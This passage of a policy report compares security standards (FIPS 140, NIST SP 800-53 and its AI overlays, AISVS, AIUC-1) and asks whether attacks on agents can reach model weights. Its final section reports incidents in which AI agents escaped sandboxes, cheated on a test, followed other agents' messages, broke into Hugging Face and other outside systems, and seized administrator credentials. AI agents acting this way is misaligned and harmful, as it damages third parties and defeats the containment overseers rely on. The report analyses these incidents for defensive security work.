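The most obvious benefit is that buyers and suppliers share a definition of each level. A plant operator in Japan can order an SL2 component from a German supplier without negotiating what SL2 means, and experts in both countries can object to the definition during the votes, before it takes effect.

Slow revision also leaves time to make the requirements testable. The companion standard to ISO/IEC 19790 specifies what laboratories test and what evidence they collect from the maker, so that different laboratories should reach the same result. But conforming products can still be insecure. 808bits lists several validated products that had serious flaws. In one of them, a YubiKey (a small device for logging in), the self-tests that FIPS requires caused the flaw.

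Buyers gain most from the stability. A new FIPS 140-3 certificate normally stays active for five years, long enough for a manufacturer to design a product around the module and sell it. As with the voting systems, a change can be expensive even when everyone has known the date for years. Frequent changes to the weight-security levels would impose much larger costs on an AI developer building a secure data center.

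### Grading, consensus or testing?

Grading alone does not make a standard slow. ISO/IEC 27001, a widely used standard for managing information security, has no security levels, but its editions came out eight and nine years apart, in 2005, 2013 and 2022. Several parts of IEC 62443 have similar intervals. NIST's algorithm lists for FIPS 140, which has four levels, change about every five months.

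Levels can still add to the argument over a draft. In 2007 NIST proposed a version of FIPS 140-3 with a fifth level, and in 2009 it went back to four. Disagreement over the fifth level may have delayed the standard, but NIST took another ten years to issue it after dropping that level. The drafters of a graded standard must also decide at which level each new requirement starts to apply.

The number of people who have to agree seems to matter more. NIST can change its own algorithm list as soon as it approves an algorithm, whereas national members must vote on a change to the main text of ISO/IEC 19790. But FIPS 140-3 adopted an international text that had existed since 2012, so agreeing on that text cannot explain most of its last seven years of delay.

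Laboratory testing and review cause a separate delay for products after a standard is published. NIST was already reporting a "significant backlog" on September 17, 2020, five days before the first submissions under FIPS 140-3, so the new edition did not cause the backlog. In June 2024, NIST began issuing interim certificates, valid for two years instead of five, to modules submitted before 2024. It says this "greatly ramped up" processing. The security levels stayed the same, which is further evidence that this part of the delay comes from how the program works.

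For agents, product testing could be a bigger obstacle than slow revision. A FIPS 140 certificate applies to a specific version of a module, and developers may release several more versions while one is under review. Amazon had version 5 of its AWS-LC encryption library in the queue by late October 2026, but in December the newest certified version was version 4. Agent software would have the same problem if every release needed a laboratory's approval.

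## NIST SP 800-53 and its unfinished controls for AI agents

NIST's SP 800-53 is a closer model for rules on agents than FIPS 140, because it covers whole information systems, including their applications and people, while FIPS 140 grades a single component. In August 2025, NIST finished a small update to SP 800-53 that had taken about five weeks. The same month, it announced a series of overlays for AI systems, two of them for agents. As of December 2, 2026, the project's page listed no public draft of any overlay.

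### How the baselines work

SP 800-53 contains more than 1,000 controls and control enhancements, which are additions that strengthen or extend a control. No organization would need them all, so a companion document, SP 800-53B, sorts many of them into low, moderate and high baselines. NIST sets out how to choose one:

1. The organization rates the harm that would follow if the system lost confidentiality, integrity or availability, giving each a rating of low, moderate or high.
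2. The highest of the three ratings becomes the system's impact level.
3. The organization starts from the baseline for that level.
4. It then tailors the baseline by adding, removing or adjusting controls, and records its reasons.

An agent that answers questions from published brochures might be low on all three ratings. If its owner also lets it approve large payments, without changing the model, its integrity rating could rise to high, and the whole system would then start from the high baseline.

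RAND and IEC 62443 define their levels by the attacker, whereas these baselines depend on the harm a failure would cause. A stronger attacker therefore doesn't change a system's impact level, though it may make the baseline's controls inadequate. The high baseline is not equivalent to SL4 or SL5, because it does not assume that an organization faces insider threats or advanced persistent threats (skilled, well-funded groups that pursue a target over a long period). NIST advises organizations that face either to add controls.

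### What an overlay changes

Tailoring adapts a baseline to one system, while an overlay adapts it to a whole class of systems. An overlay can "add, modify, or eliminate controls" (Pillitteri and Vassilev, 2025, *Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays*) and set values that SP 800-53 leaves to each organization. Anyone may write an overlay, and the draft SL5 standard is one written outside NIST.

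NIST (2026) published an annotated outline of its overlay for predictive AI, which forecasts or classifies things. One of its use cases is screening job applicants' resumes. The outline starts from the moderate baseline and works through 11 controls, including these four:

| Control | In the moderate baseline? | What the outline adds |
|---|---|---|
| Least Privilege | Yes | Advice to limit the access of software services and AI agents as well as people |
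| Vulnerability Monitoring and Scanning | Yes | Times to scan, such as at deployment and after significant changes to the model |
| Prevent Exfiltration | No | The control enhancement itself, with advice on stopping users from extracting the model or its training data |
| Detect Unauthorized Commands | No | The control enhancement itself, with advice on checking incoming data for system commands |

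Six of the 11 controls are additions to the moderate baseline. NIST added discussion to all 11 and filled in a blank in one, the scanning control, but did not change the wording of any requirement. The outline lists 48 further candidates, all from the existing catalog, although NIST asked reviewers to suggest controls that the catalog lacks. If this pattern continues, the catalog's main text could stay the same for years while NIST revises the advice on AI.

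Agents may need larger changes. The outline compares detecting unauthorized commands to detecting SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands where an application expects ordinary data. Software can look for the fixed syntax of database commands, but malicious instructions to an agent can be in ordinary English, so the same requirement would need quite different advice.

### Revision 5 took seven years

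NIST published Revision 4 of SP 800-53 in 2013 and Revision 5 in September 2020. NIST's *The Next Generation Security and Privacy Controls* calls Revision 5 "a complete renovation". According to Wikipedia's *NIST Special Publication 800-53*, the first public draft of Revision 5 came out in August 2017, and NIST planned to publish the final version in March 2019. The final version was 18 months late, reportedly because of a possible disagreement between federal agencies, including the White House office that reviews regulations.

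The baselines followed on October 29, 2020. NIST based them on a 2017 review by several agencies, along with later input and data on attacks. NIST (2020) last updated the document in December 2020, and every change in its table of corrections was editorial. The choice of controls in each baseline was therefore more than six years old by December 2026.

### Release 5.2.0 took five weeks

NIST began issuing smaller updates in 2023. Release 5.1.1, which NIST (2023) called its first "patch release", added one control and three enhancements in response to recent vulnerabilities in identity and access management systems. The public had two weeks to comment.

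The next update, Release 5.2.0, began with an executive order in June 2025. Biometric Update's *NIST revision of SP 800-53 highlights rising stakes in patch, update security* reports that the order set a deadline of September 2. NIST's *Public Comments on SP 800-53 Controls* (2016), a page the agency still updates, gives the later dates:

| Date in 2025 | Step |
|---|---|
| July 22 | NIST published the draft |
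| August 5 | The two-week comment period ended |
| August 22 | NIST published a preview of the changes |
| August 27 | NIST issued the final release |

The draft of 5.2.0 became final in 36 days, compared with 37 months for Revision 5, but it contained far less new material. It added one control and two enhancements, revised one existing enhancement, and updated the discussion of six other entries, though Biometric Update called it a "major revision". NIST also changed many cross-references. New and revised requirements made up well under 1% of the catalog.

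The subject was also relatively familiar. NIST's *Draft SP 800-53 Controls on Secure and Reliable Patches Available for Comment* (2025) covered how to release and install software updates safely. The additions include a standard format for security logs and a review of why an update failed. Companies already did both, so NIST did not have to wait for researchers to invent a defense.

NIST credits a new commenting system for the short comment period and says it wants to issue standards "at the pace of technology." The presidential deadline probably helped too, but a short review evidently doesn't require one. Release 5.1.1 also had a two-week comment period, and NIST attributed that release to vulnerabilities, not to an order.

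Release 5.2.0 only partly tests whether graded standards must be slow to change, because NIST left all three baselines unchanged. It shows that NIST can quickly change a catalog that has levels attached to it, but not that it can quickly change the levels. SP 800-53B requires public review of proposed baseline changes, partly to keep the baselines stable, but sets no minimum length for that review. NIST may therefore be able to change a baseline in five weeks, though it has not yet done so.

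Organizations can also adopt changes much later than NIST publishes them. Those already using Revision 5 may defer the changes in Release 5.1.1 until NIST issues Release 6.0.0. NIST's public comments page, updated in July 2026, still listed 5.2.0 as the newest release, so an organization could have left out the 2023 additions for 32 months after Release 5.1.1 and still been on NIST's schedule.

### The overlays for AI systems

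NIST's concept paper for the AI overlays, announced on August 14, 2025, proposed five use cases: generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and security controls for AI developers. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* distinguishes groups of agents from single agents mainly by their ability to coordinate. The project also covers protecting model weights, so NIST is using one catalog, SP 800-53, for both weights and agents while planning separate overlays.

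NIST originally hoped to publish a draft for the first use case early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. In the January 2026 outline, it instead planned to publish two drafts by the end of June: an overview of the method and the predictive AI overlay. Overlays for generative AI, developers and agents would follow, in that order. NIST aimed to finalize the whole series in 2027, "pending available resources."

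NIST's *News & Updates* lists 25 announcements between December 2, 2025, and April 20, 2026, none of them for a draft overlay. By December 2, 2026, five months after the revised target, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still listed only the concept paper and the outline, with no draft for single agents or groups of agents.

The page's newest entry, from October 20, renames "Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems" to "Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems". The name changed because an executive order of September 29 told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". The change added no controls and left the planned use cases the same, and it does not mean that NIST is writing rules for machines more capable than people.

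The next table compares the project with the main AI threat catalogs over the same months.

| Period | NIST's AI overlays | MITRE ATLAS | OWASP Top 10 lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| August to October 2025 | Concept paper | Version 5.0.0 and an October update | – |
| November 2025 to January 2026 | Outline for predictive AI | Version 5.1.0 | First list for agents |
| February to April 2026 | – | Version 5.4.0 | – |
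| May to July 2026 | Target date for two drafts passed | Release 2026.05, on a new monthly schedule | – |
| August to November 2026 | New name | Monthly schedule | Third list for language-model applications |

ATLAS's version numbers imply two more releases between 5.1.0 and 5.4.0, for a total of at least seven between September 2025 and May 2026. If MITRE then kept to its monthly schedule, it had published at least 13 by the end of November 2026. In the same period, OWASP published two Top 10 lists and NIST published no draft overlays.

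### Why the overlays are late

Grading is an unlikely cause of the delay because the planned AI overlays have no levels. NIST assumes users have already applied the moderate baseline, though it asked reviewers whether to keep that assumption. The overlays are also voluntary and, unlike ISO and IEC standards, do not have to pass a vote of national members. NIST's project page gives no reason for the missed dates.

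The overlay for agents has to wait because NIST starts with predictive AI. That is a sensible place to test the method, since companies have used predictive AI for longer and its behavior is narrower. But this order leaves the fastest-changing systems until last, and a delay to an earlier overlay may also delay the one for agents.

The overlays also depend on NIST's own threat catalog, a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. NIST builds each overlay by matching attacks in the taxonomy to controls in SP 800-53, and the January outline used the 2025 edition. On November 9, 2026, NIST (2026) published a draft of the next edition, which focuses on agents and has a new index of attacks on them. Comments were open until December 18. NIST could write the agent overlay from the older taxonomy, but waiting for the new one would give it a better list of attacks to match to controls.

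Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) reports that the most common position in responses to NIST's request for information on agent security was that NIST should extend its existing documents, for example with overlays, instead of creating a new framework. Amazon, Microsoft and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology were among those in favor. Large companies that already follow NIST's documents would save money this way, so their support does not prove that overlays are the most secure option. Still, their assessors already know the catalog, and Pillitteri and Vassilev point out that NIST's existing assessment procedures would still apply.

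In the meantime, organizations can apply many of the existing controls to agents. Least Privilege is already in the moderate baseline, and a company can use it to limit an agent's access to files. Pillitteri and Vassilev list 11 existing controls that could help against model poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a model. But organizations still lack an agreed selection of controls for agents and agreed values for the blanks in those controls. Without these, two companies could both say they follow SP 800-53 and give their agents very different permissions.

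Even a final overlay for agents would leave some threats for other documents to cover. The moderate baseline does not assume insiders or advanced persistent threats, so an overlay built on it would suit a company aiming for RAND's SL2 better than one aiming for SL4. A developer aiming for a higher level would need to start from a stronger set of controls or use a second overlay.

### CMMC and the naming of fixed editions

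A rule can still require an old edition of a NIST document long after NIST has replaced it. Level 2 of the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), the US Defense Department's program for checking contractors' security, applies to many companies that handle sensitive but unclassified information. Its requirements come from SP 800-171, a shorter NIST document based on SP 800-53's moderate baseline.

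The Defense Department proposed its CMMC rule in December 2023, when Revision 2 of SP 800-171 was current. NIST published Revision 3 in May 2024, but the final CMMC rule that October still required Revision 2. When the department began putting CMMC requirements into contracts in November 2025, Level 2 assessments still used Revision 2, 18 months after NIST had replaced it.

This was partly deliberate. A contract clause had required contractors to follow whichever edition of SP 800-171 was in effect when the department invited bids. In early May 2024, less than two weeks before Revision 3 appeared, the department changed the clause to name Revision 2, to give companies time for an orderly transition. The choice of edition matters because Revision 2 has 110 requirements and Revision 3 has 97, some with blanks that someone has to fill in before an assessor can test them.

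US law makes such freezes common. When a federal regulation incorporates an outside document by reference, it normally adopts only the edition the government approved. The agency must amend the regulation, usually after publishing a proposal and taking comments, before a later edition has legal force under it. Without this rule, NIST could change contractors' legal duties by publishing a new document, and companies could not know what they had agreed to.

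Guidance can be more flexible because nobody loses a contract for failing to follow it. NIST says references in SP 800-53B to its publications mean the most recent version unless otherwise stated. But it advises anyone writing an overlay to name the version of SP 800-53 they used, state how long the overlay will be in effect, and list any special events that should trigger an update. An overlay for agents could, for example, expire after 18 months, which would at least force its writers to review it.

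An expiry date in an overlay would not update a regulation that named the old edition. Threat catalogs would have the same problem. If a regulation required developers to address the attacks in ATLAS release 2026.05, it would not cover attacks added in later releases, no matter how often MITRE updated the catalog.

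## AISVS and AIUC-1: testable standards for AI applications and agents

NIST has not yet published its overlays for agents, but two other organizations have published testable requirements for AI applications and agents. OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* has three levels but only one stable edition so far. AIUC-1, from the startup Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), has a new edition every quarter but no levels. Neither is yet a graded standard that changes quickly, but each shows how part of one might work.

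### The three levels of AISVS

Version 1.0 of AISVS has 191 requirements in 12 chapters, which cover topics from training data to monitoring. Each requirement belongs to one of three levels. OWASP modeled AISVS on its Application Security Verification Standard, a testable standard for ordinary web applications.

| Level | What it provides | Where OWASP recommends it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Essential controls | All AI applications, including low-risk internal tools |
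| 2 | Standard controls for sensitive data or consequential decisions | Production systems and those that customers use |
| 3 | Advanced controls against sophisticated attacks | Critical infrastructure, safety-critical AI and high-value targets |

OWASP tells organizations to choose a level based on their system's risk, and says most production systems should aim for at least Level 2. Unlike RAND's, its level descriptions don't specify the attacker's budget or staff, so AISVS Level 3 is not equivalent to SL3. A developer might build a customer service agent to AISVS Level 3 on top of a model whose weights have only SL2 protection.

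According to OWASP's *Preface* to AISVS, an assessor must be able to check every requirement objectively by testing, inspection or audit. Each requirement must also address a risk specific to AI, so a company still needs another standard for the ordinary parts of its application. In *OWASP AISVS 1.0*, Mark Beard, a consultant at the assurance firm LRQA, welcomes the standard as "practical, testable and vendor-neutral". Assurance firms stand to gain business from a new standard, so more useful evidence will come from assessors who have tried to apply it.

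### Attacks or lasting properties?

Requirement C9.4.3, which applies to agents, reads: "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule." An agent's credentials are the keys or passwords it uses to prove its identity to other systems. Replacing them regularly limits how long a stolen one is useful. An assessor can ask for the schedule and check the logs to see whether the company followed it.

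This requirement should last because it applies however the attacker got the credential. It is also lenient, since a company that replaces credentials once a year could pass as easily as one that replaces them every hour. NIST's SP 800-53 has the same weakness where it leaves values blank for each organization to fill in.

Most chapter titles also name lasting parts of a system, such as access control, supply chains and memory. The clearest exception is the chapter on the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to tools and data. If developers move to a different protocol, that chapter may need replacing, while the one on access control would still apply. New attack methods probably also affect the chapter on adversarial robustness more than most.

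OWASP puts much of the detail about attacks in a separate Research Wiki. For each of the 191 requirements, the wiki lists attack techniques, known software flaws and real incidents that the requirement defends against. It also suggests how to verify the requirement and notes unsolved research problems. Contributors can therefore record a new attack without changing the standard, as long as an existing requirement covers it. The wiki resembles an annex, but it adds no requirements.

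### Locked releases and version numbers

OWASP locks the folder that contains a stable release and does all further work in a new folder, so assessors can keep using 1.0 while contributors debate the next version. The next minor version, 1.01, is already in progress. Minor versions can add, remove or materially edit requirements, and major versions can change chapters and sections. The standard's revision interval can't be measured yet because it has only one edition, and OWASP's project page gives no release date for either version.

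Requirement numbers may change between versions, so OWASP recommends citing "v1.0-C9.4.3" instead of "C9.4.3". A citation without a version refers to the latest text, so a contract that leaves out the version could end up referring to a different requirement, as with "LLM06" on OWASP's list of risks.

The meaning of a whole level can change too. If version 1.01 adds five requirements at Level 2, "AISVS Level 2" becomes harder to reach even though OWASP has not changed the level's description. Buyers who cite a level therefore have to choose between naming a version, which fixes the requirements, and omitting it, which keeps them current.

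### How AIUC-1 certification works

AIUC launched AIUC-1 in 2025. The July 15, 2026 edition has 51 active requirements under six headings: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society. Each requirement has more detailed controls, some mandatory and others supplemental. AIUC reproduced this edition in supplementary material to its *Response to Consultation*, a filing with the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system.

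AIUC's filing gives the example of an agent that might issue an unauthorized refund. To meet requirement D003, on unsafe tool calls, a company could show an auditor which tools the agent may use, the limits on its transactions and the records of its past calls. It could also require a person to approve sensitive actions. For requirement D004, an outside tester then tries to make the agent take unauthorized actions or reach restricted data.

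Like AISVS, AIUC-1 mostly describes lasting properties. Its requirements include limiting an agent's access to data and preventing actions beyond its authorized privileges. Two requirements do name prompt injection, one on testing and one on detection. The testing requirement refers to an "adversarial threat taxonomy", so testers can use newer attacks before AIUC revises the requirement.

Many of AIUC-1's requirements call for "safeguards" without specifying how well they must work. The requirement on catastrophic misuse, such as help with biological weapons, is to "implement or document guardrails". Lenny Zeltser, a security executive, warns in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that documentation alone can satisfy some requirements in the safety and society domains. A buyer concerned about those risks should ask what the testers did.

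Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from a company that makes customer service agents, divides the process into scoping, evidence collection, technical testing and a final audit report. Three organizations take part:

1. The vendor decides which agent to certify and chooses an auditor.
2. The auditor, which AIUC has accredited, examines the vendor's safeguards.
3. AIUC tests the agent, reviews the auditor's material and issues the certificate.

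Schellman was the first accredited AIUC-1 auditor. BSI also offers audits through its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, and Sensiba has provisional accreditation. According to Sensiba, auditors must look at production code, configuration and logs, and the agent must face thousands of adversarial prompts before AIUC issues a certificate.

In an article for the Cloud Security Alliance, Schellman estimates that AIUC-1 certification takes about four to eight weeks for most organizations. OpenSSL waited 19 months between releasing its software and receiving a FIPS certificate. If AIUC-1 certification took that long, AIUC would replace the text about six times before the first certificate arrived, which would defeat the purpose of quarterly revision. These times don't show which process examines a product more thoroughly.

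A certificate lasts 12 months, but Fin explains that it remains valid only if the agent undergoes technical tests at least every three months. In the July edition, this interval also appears in five requirements, which cover harmful outputs, outputs outside the agent's purpose, customer-defined risks, false answers and unsafe tool calls. The requirement for adversarial testing, which covers prompt injection, does not itself set an interval.

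### What changes each quarter

The April 2026 update reportedly affected 14 requirements and 23 controls. The July update reportedly affected eight requirements and 41 controls, with a focus on coding agents. Two requirements in the July edition fit that focus especially well, one to prevent leaks of passwords and other secrets and one to promote secure patterns in code that an agent writes.

AIUC-1 has grown very little, although those figures suggest high turnover. LatticeFlow AI's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard* lists 49 items in the January 2026 edition, compared with 51 requirements in July. The items appear to be the same units that AIUC calls requirements. AIUC leaves retired numbers in the list, and only two are marked as retired, both of which it merged into other requirements in its update for the first quarter of 2026. AIUC added two requirements by July if the January count already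 reflected those mergers, or four if it did not.

The April and July updates together reportedly affected requirements 22 times, so at least 18 of those changes must have been to existing requirements. Additions expanded the list by 4% to 8% in six months. Counting every requirement affected, turnover was about 29% in April (14 of 49) and 16% in July (8 of 51). These turnover figures may include small wording changes, so they are an upper limit on how much of the standard's substance changed.

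The July update also affected more controls than the April one but fewer requirements, as one would expect if AIUC kept its general requirements fairly stable and put most of the new material in the details below them. NIST similarly updates its lists of approved algorithms without changing the FIPS 140 levels.

AIUC can revise its standard this often partly because it owns the text and, unlike ISO and IEC, does not need the votes of national members. This supports the idea that revision speed depends more on how many people have to agree than on whether the requirements are testable. AIUC-1 is weaker evidence on whether levels slow a standard down, because it has no levels.

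### What a June certificate shows in December

Suppose AIUC certifies a coding agent on June 15, 2026, against the April edition. The July edition then introduces new rules for coding agents, and another edition is due in October under the quarterly schedule. In December, a buyer sees the certificate and wants to know what it still means.

That depends first on the transition rule. Zeltser reports that the certificate reflects only the annual audit. If so, the vendor can wait until the audit due in June 2027 to meet the new requirements, or adopt them sooner. Under a stricter rule, new requirements could apply from the next quarterly test. The vendor would then have to meet the July edition by September, but would also need to prepare for a new text up to four times a year.

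Under the annual rule, the buyer in December knows that the agent met the April requirements in June, in the configuration the auditor examined. If the agent also passed its tests in September and December, the buyer has recent evidence about its behavior. Those tests may include attacks that nobody knew about in April. But the certificate does not show whether the vendor meets the requirements AIUC added in July. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the results of the latest quarterly test.

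The vendor may also have changed the agent. In its filing, AIUC recommends that financial institutions reassess an agent after a material change, such as a new model version, new tools, wider permissions or changed developer instructions. If the vendor switched to a new model in October, the June audit and the September test would both apply to an agent that customers no longer use.

If the April edition appeared mid-month, its text was two months old when AIUC issued the certificate and will be 14 months old when the certificate expires. Its average age over the certificate's one-year term is eight months.

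If a vendor starts an audit against the newest quarterly edition at a random time, the text will be 1.5 months old on average. Holding the certificate for a year adds six months to the average age, bringing it to 7.5 months. If AIUC published only once a year, the text would average six months old at the audit and 12 months old over the life of the certificate. Monthly publication would lower the latter figure only to 6.5 months. Once a standard comes out every quarter, auditing more often does more to keep certificates current than publishing more often.

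### Certificates that are hard to compare

If vendors can keep a certificate for a year without meeting later editions, the certificates valid at any given time will refer to four or five different editions. If one coding agent is certified in June and another in August, both vendors can truthfully advertise AIUC-1 certification, but only the second has had to meet the July requirements. The agent certified in June might still be safer, since its vendor may already have had better safeguards.

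Printing the edition on each certificate would help. AIUC recommends that financial institutions' own assurance records include the version of the criteria, the date and scope of testing, and any unresolved findings. A buyer who knows the edition could use AIUC's public changelog to see how it differs from others. AIUC also doesn't reuse the numbers of retired requirements, so a reader of an old report that cites E007 can still find the requirement that absorbed it.

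However, few buyers will do this for every supplier, and certificates exist largely to save them the work. Lagonsin (2026), in *Cloud Security Alliance adds AIUC-1 to STAR Registry*, reports that certified companies can now display an AIUC-1 trustmark in a registry that customers use to compare the security of cloud and AI services. Buyers can easily recognize a single mark, but it encourages them to treat all certified agents as equivalent.

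Differences in scope also make comparison harder. Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as one and which of its tools and data the audit covers. One company might certify an agent with access to its customers' live accounts, while another certifies one that can only read help pages. AIUC proposed a definition of "agent" for the Financial Stability Board's glossary in July 2026, so it could presumably adopt one for its own standard.

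Frequent revision would be even more of a problem for a standard with levels, since companies might promise several years in advance to reach a certain level. AISVS's locked versions would keep the meaning of such a promise fixed, but someone would still have to decide when the old version was no longer good enough.

### AIUC's commercial interest

AIUC acknowledges in its filing that it stands to gain commercially when more organizations use outside assurance. It writes the standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents and issues the certificates. It also sells insurance for AI agents, which the certification makes possible. Zeltser cites Zack Korman's argument that this arrangement creates conflicts of interest at every step, and compares it to that of the credit rating agencies, which were paid by the companies they rated. Auditors have a similar conflict because the vendor chooses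 them and they compete for repeat business.

AIUC's founders reply that the insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they would lose money if certified agents failed. This is reasonable, but it applies only to agents that AIUC insures, and only to the extent that AIUC keeps the risk instead of passing it to other insurers. When a vendor buys a certificate without insurance, AIUC gains a customer without risking a claim. A serious failure could still damage AIUC's reputation, but that may not be enough to keep it strict, since the rating agencies also had reputations to protect.

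More established organizations have begun to work with AIUC. Bramwell (2026) reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) announced a joint certification with AIUC in October. AICPA also governs SOC 2, a common audit for companies that provide services to other businesses. Zeltser had objected that AIUC gave itself the authority to accredit auditors. The partnership could partly answer that objection if it gives AICPA a say in who may audit and how.

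The Cloud Security Alliance's recognition of AIUC-1 is not fully independent, since Sensiba lists the alliance among the organizations that helped develop the standard. Certifications are also becoming more common. Bramwell's *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* reports that in November 2026 the accounting software company BlackLine announced it was the first "agentic financial operations platform" to earn one. Such announcements show that vendors value the certificate, but they could value it even if it did little for security.

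### Are certified agents harder to attack?

Neither AIUC's filing nor Zeltser's review offers evidence that attacks succeed less often against certified agents than against similar uncertified ones. Passing a test of thousands of adversarial prompts is some evidence of resistance, but its value depends on how hard the prompts are and what share an agent can fail and still pass. A vendor could also learn to block familiar test prompts without making its agent much safer against new ones.

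A simple comparison of certified and uncertified agents could mislead, because vendors that seek certification may already take more care than others. A better study would test the same agents before and after certification, using attacks that neither the vendors nor AIUC had seen. Insurance claims might eventually provide evidence about real losses, but AIUC would have to publish figures for uncertified agents too, or find another insurer that could.

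AIUC warned the Financial Stability Board that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods could create "correlated false confidence." If AIUC's tests miss a kind of attack, every agent it certifies may have the same weakness, and quarterly revision would help only after someone noticed the gap.

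## Whether attacks on agents can reach model weights

Many vendors that certify an agent under AIUC-1 probably rent access to another company's model, so they have no weights to lose. A model developer's own agents, however, may work on the same network as its weights. Defenders can therefore separate application threats from weight theft for most customers' agents, but this is much harder for developers' agents. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing took administrator control of part of the company's research infrastructure, although there is no public evidence that they took any weights.

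### A customer's agent and a developer's agent

A customer's agent usually runs on the customer's computers or in a rented cloud account. It sends text to the developer's servers and gets text back, while the weights stay on those servers. If a hidden instruction in an email hijacks the agent, the attacker might get the customer's files and email, and the key the agent uses to call the model. None of these gives access to the developer's storage. The attacker would still need a separate flaw in the developer's systems, and could look for one just as easily from an ordinary paid account.

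Some agents run close to the model weights. A company that runs a model on its own servers may keep the agent and the weights on the same network. Some developers also run customers' agents on their own computers, where a hijacked agent's ability to reach the weights depends on how well it is isolated.

A developer's own agents write software, run experiments and take tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that by early April, the company's internal use of autonomous agents had outgrown traditional access controls and monitoring. In a risk assessment of its Mythos Preview model, Anthropic found that people used the model more autonomously than any earlier model, and that its skill at cybersecurity made it better at working around restrictions. An attacker who hijacked such an agent, perhaps through instructions hidden in a dataset, would already be inside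 the developer's network.

| Barrier | Customer's agent | Developer's own agent |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Limit the damage to the customer's own files and accounts | Determine whether the agent may read the weights, unless it obtains someone else's credentials |
| Network isolation | Already keeps the weights on another company's network | Separates the agent from the weights, unless a shared service connects them |
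| Limits on outgoing data | Protect the customer's data but hardly affect the weights | Slow down copying even after the other barriers fail |

These barriers work much better if they fail independently. For example, if each had a one-in-ten chance of failing during an attack, all three would fail in one attack in 1,000. If a single administrator's credential could defeat both permissions and network isolation, all three would fail in one attack in 100.

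### OpenAI's evaluation agents

The July test, called ExploitGym, measured how well models could exploit software flaws. OpenAI turned off some safeguards to see the models' full ability. The agents worked in sandboxes, or isolated computing environments, with no direct internet access, but they could reach an internal service that supplied software packages. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents exploited flaws in that service to get online on July 8, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, between July 11 and 13.

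The agents were trying to cheat on the test. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the research organization METR with Redwood Research, estimates that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorized message board and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. No outsider had hijacked them, but some agents adopted goals from other agents' messages, which resembles prompt injection with another agent as the attacker. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the example of an agent that had doubts about running unauthorized code but went ahead after another agent posted its approval.

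At Hugging Face, the agents ran code on 41 production workers and gained the equivalent of administrator access to a cluster, a group of computers managed together. They downloaded four private code repositories and some private data. OpenAI (2026) also reported in an early update that the agents had used four accounts on other services. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered public models or datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. That finding covers only tampering, and anyone can download a public model. OpenAI does not list private model weights among the things its agents took.

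The events of July 19 matter more for weight security. In separate test runs that day, agents took administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster. They also obtained credentials for systems that store the company's secrets and control access to its cloud accounts. They used these credentials to open new paths from the internet, which may have exposed a limited part of the internal infrastructure. Because agents with enough permissions could change the network boundary that was supposed to contain them, one failure weakened two barriers. OpenAI has since added controls to stop a compromised service from changing that boundary.

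In its technical report, OpenAI describes no effect on customer data or on the function and availability of its products, but it does not say whether this access could have led to model weights. Afterward, it moved the weights of the research model behind most of the attack to restricted storage, removed copies from their original research locations and began replacing the encryption keys. These steps are weak evidence that any weights were exposed, because OpenAI had good reason to restrict access to a model that had attacked another company. They do show that copies had been stored in research locations, where a compromised research system might be able to reach them.

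OpenAI's response time suggests how strict a limit on outgoing data would have to be. Eleven days passed between July 8, when the agents got online, and July 19, when an alert led OpenAI to stop the tests. To keep a thief from removing a two-terabyte model in 11 days, the limit would have to be below about 17 megabits per second. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an internal team had noticed unauthorized internet access in late May. If a thief had been copying weights from May 26 to July 19, the limit would have had to be about 3.4 megabits per second. A developer that detects intrusions slowly therefore needs a much lower limit, though these figures are only illustrations, since nobody has reported that the agents tried to copy weights.

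### Claude models in outside systems

Anthropic's September report covers four incidents in which its Claude models entered other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests built by an outside partner. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, downloading user data in bulk and deleting records. An internal research model broke into third-party accounts but stopped when it identified them as real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it failed to abort its task.

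Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that weights were at risk. Much like a customer, the partner ran agents in its own environment with a model that Anthropic supplied. Even a perfect SL5 network at Anthropic would not have prevented the attacks, because the open connection was on the partner's side. Anthropic now asks evaluators to verify their isolation before every test, state in the prompt which systems are in scope, and monitor the agents as they run. These are application security measures, and this example strongly supports grading them separately from weight security.

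A weight-security measure would matter if an outsider's agents instead broke into a developer's office systems, for example through third-party software. Separating those systems from weight storage would not prevent the break-in, but it should keep the weights out of reach.

### Did catalogs or weight-security measures cover these failures?

The next table matches each incident with the closest entries in MITRE ATLAS and OWASP's list for agents, and with measures from RAND's levels or the draft SL5 standard. The matches are approximate.

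| Incident | Were weights involved? | Closest catalog entries | Relevant weight-security measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | None reported | Rogue Agents; Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Isolated networks and limits on outgoing data |
| OpenAI's agents in its own research cluster | Not stated | Identity and Privilege Abuse; Escape to Host | Independent layers of security; separate enclaves for weights |
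| Claude models in outside systems | No sign of it | Rogue Agents; Tool Misuse | None, because the failure was at an outside evaluator |

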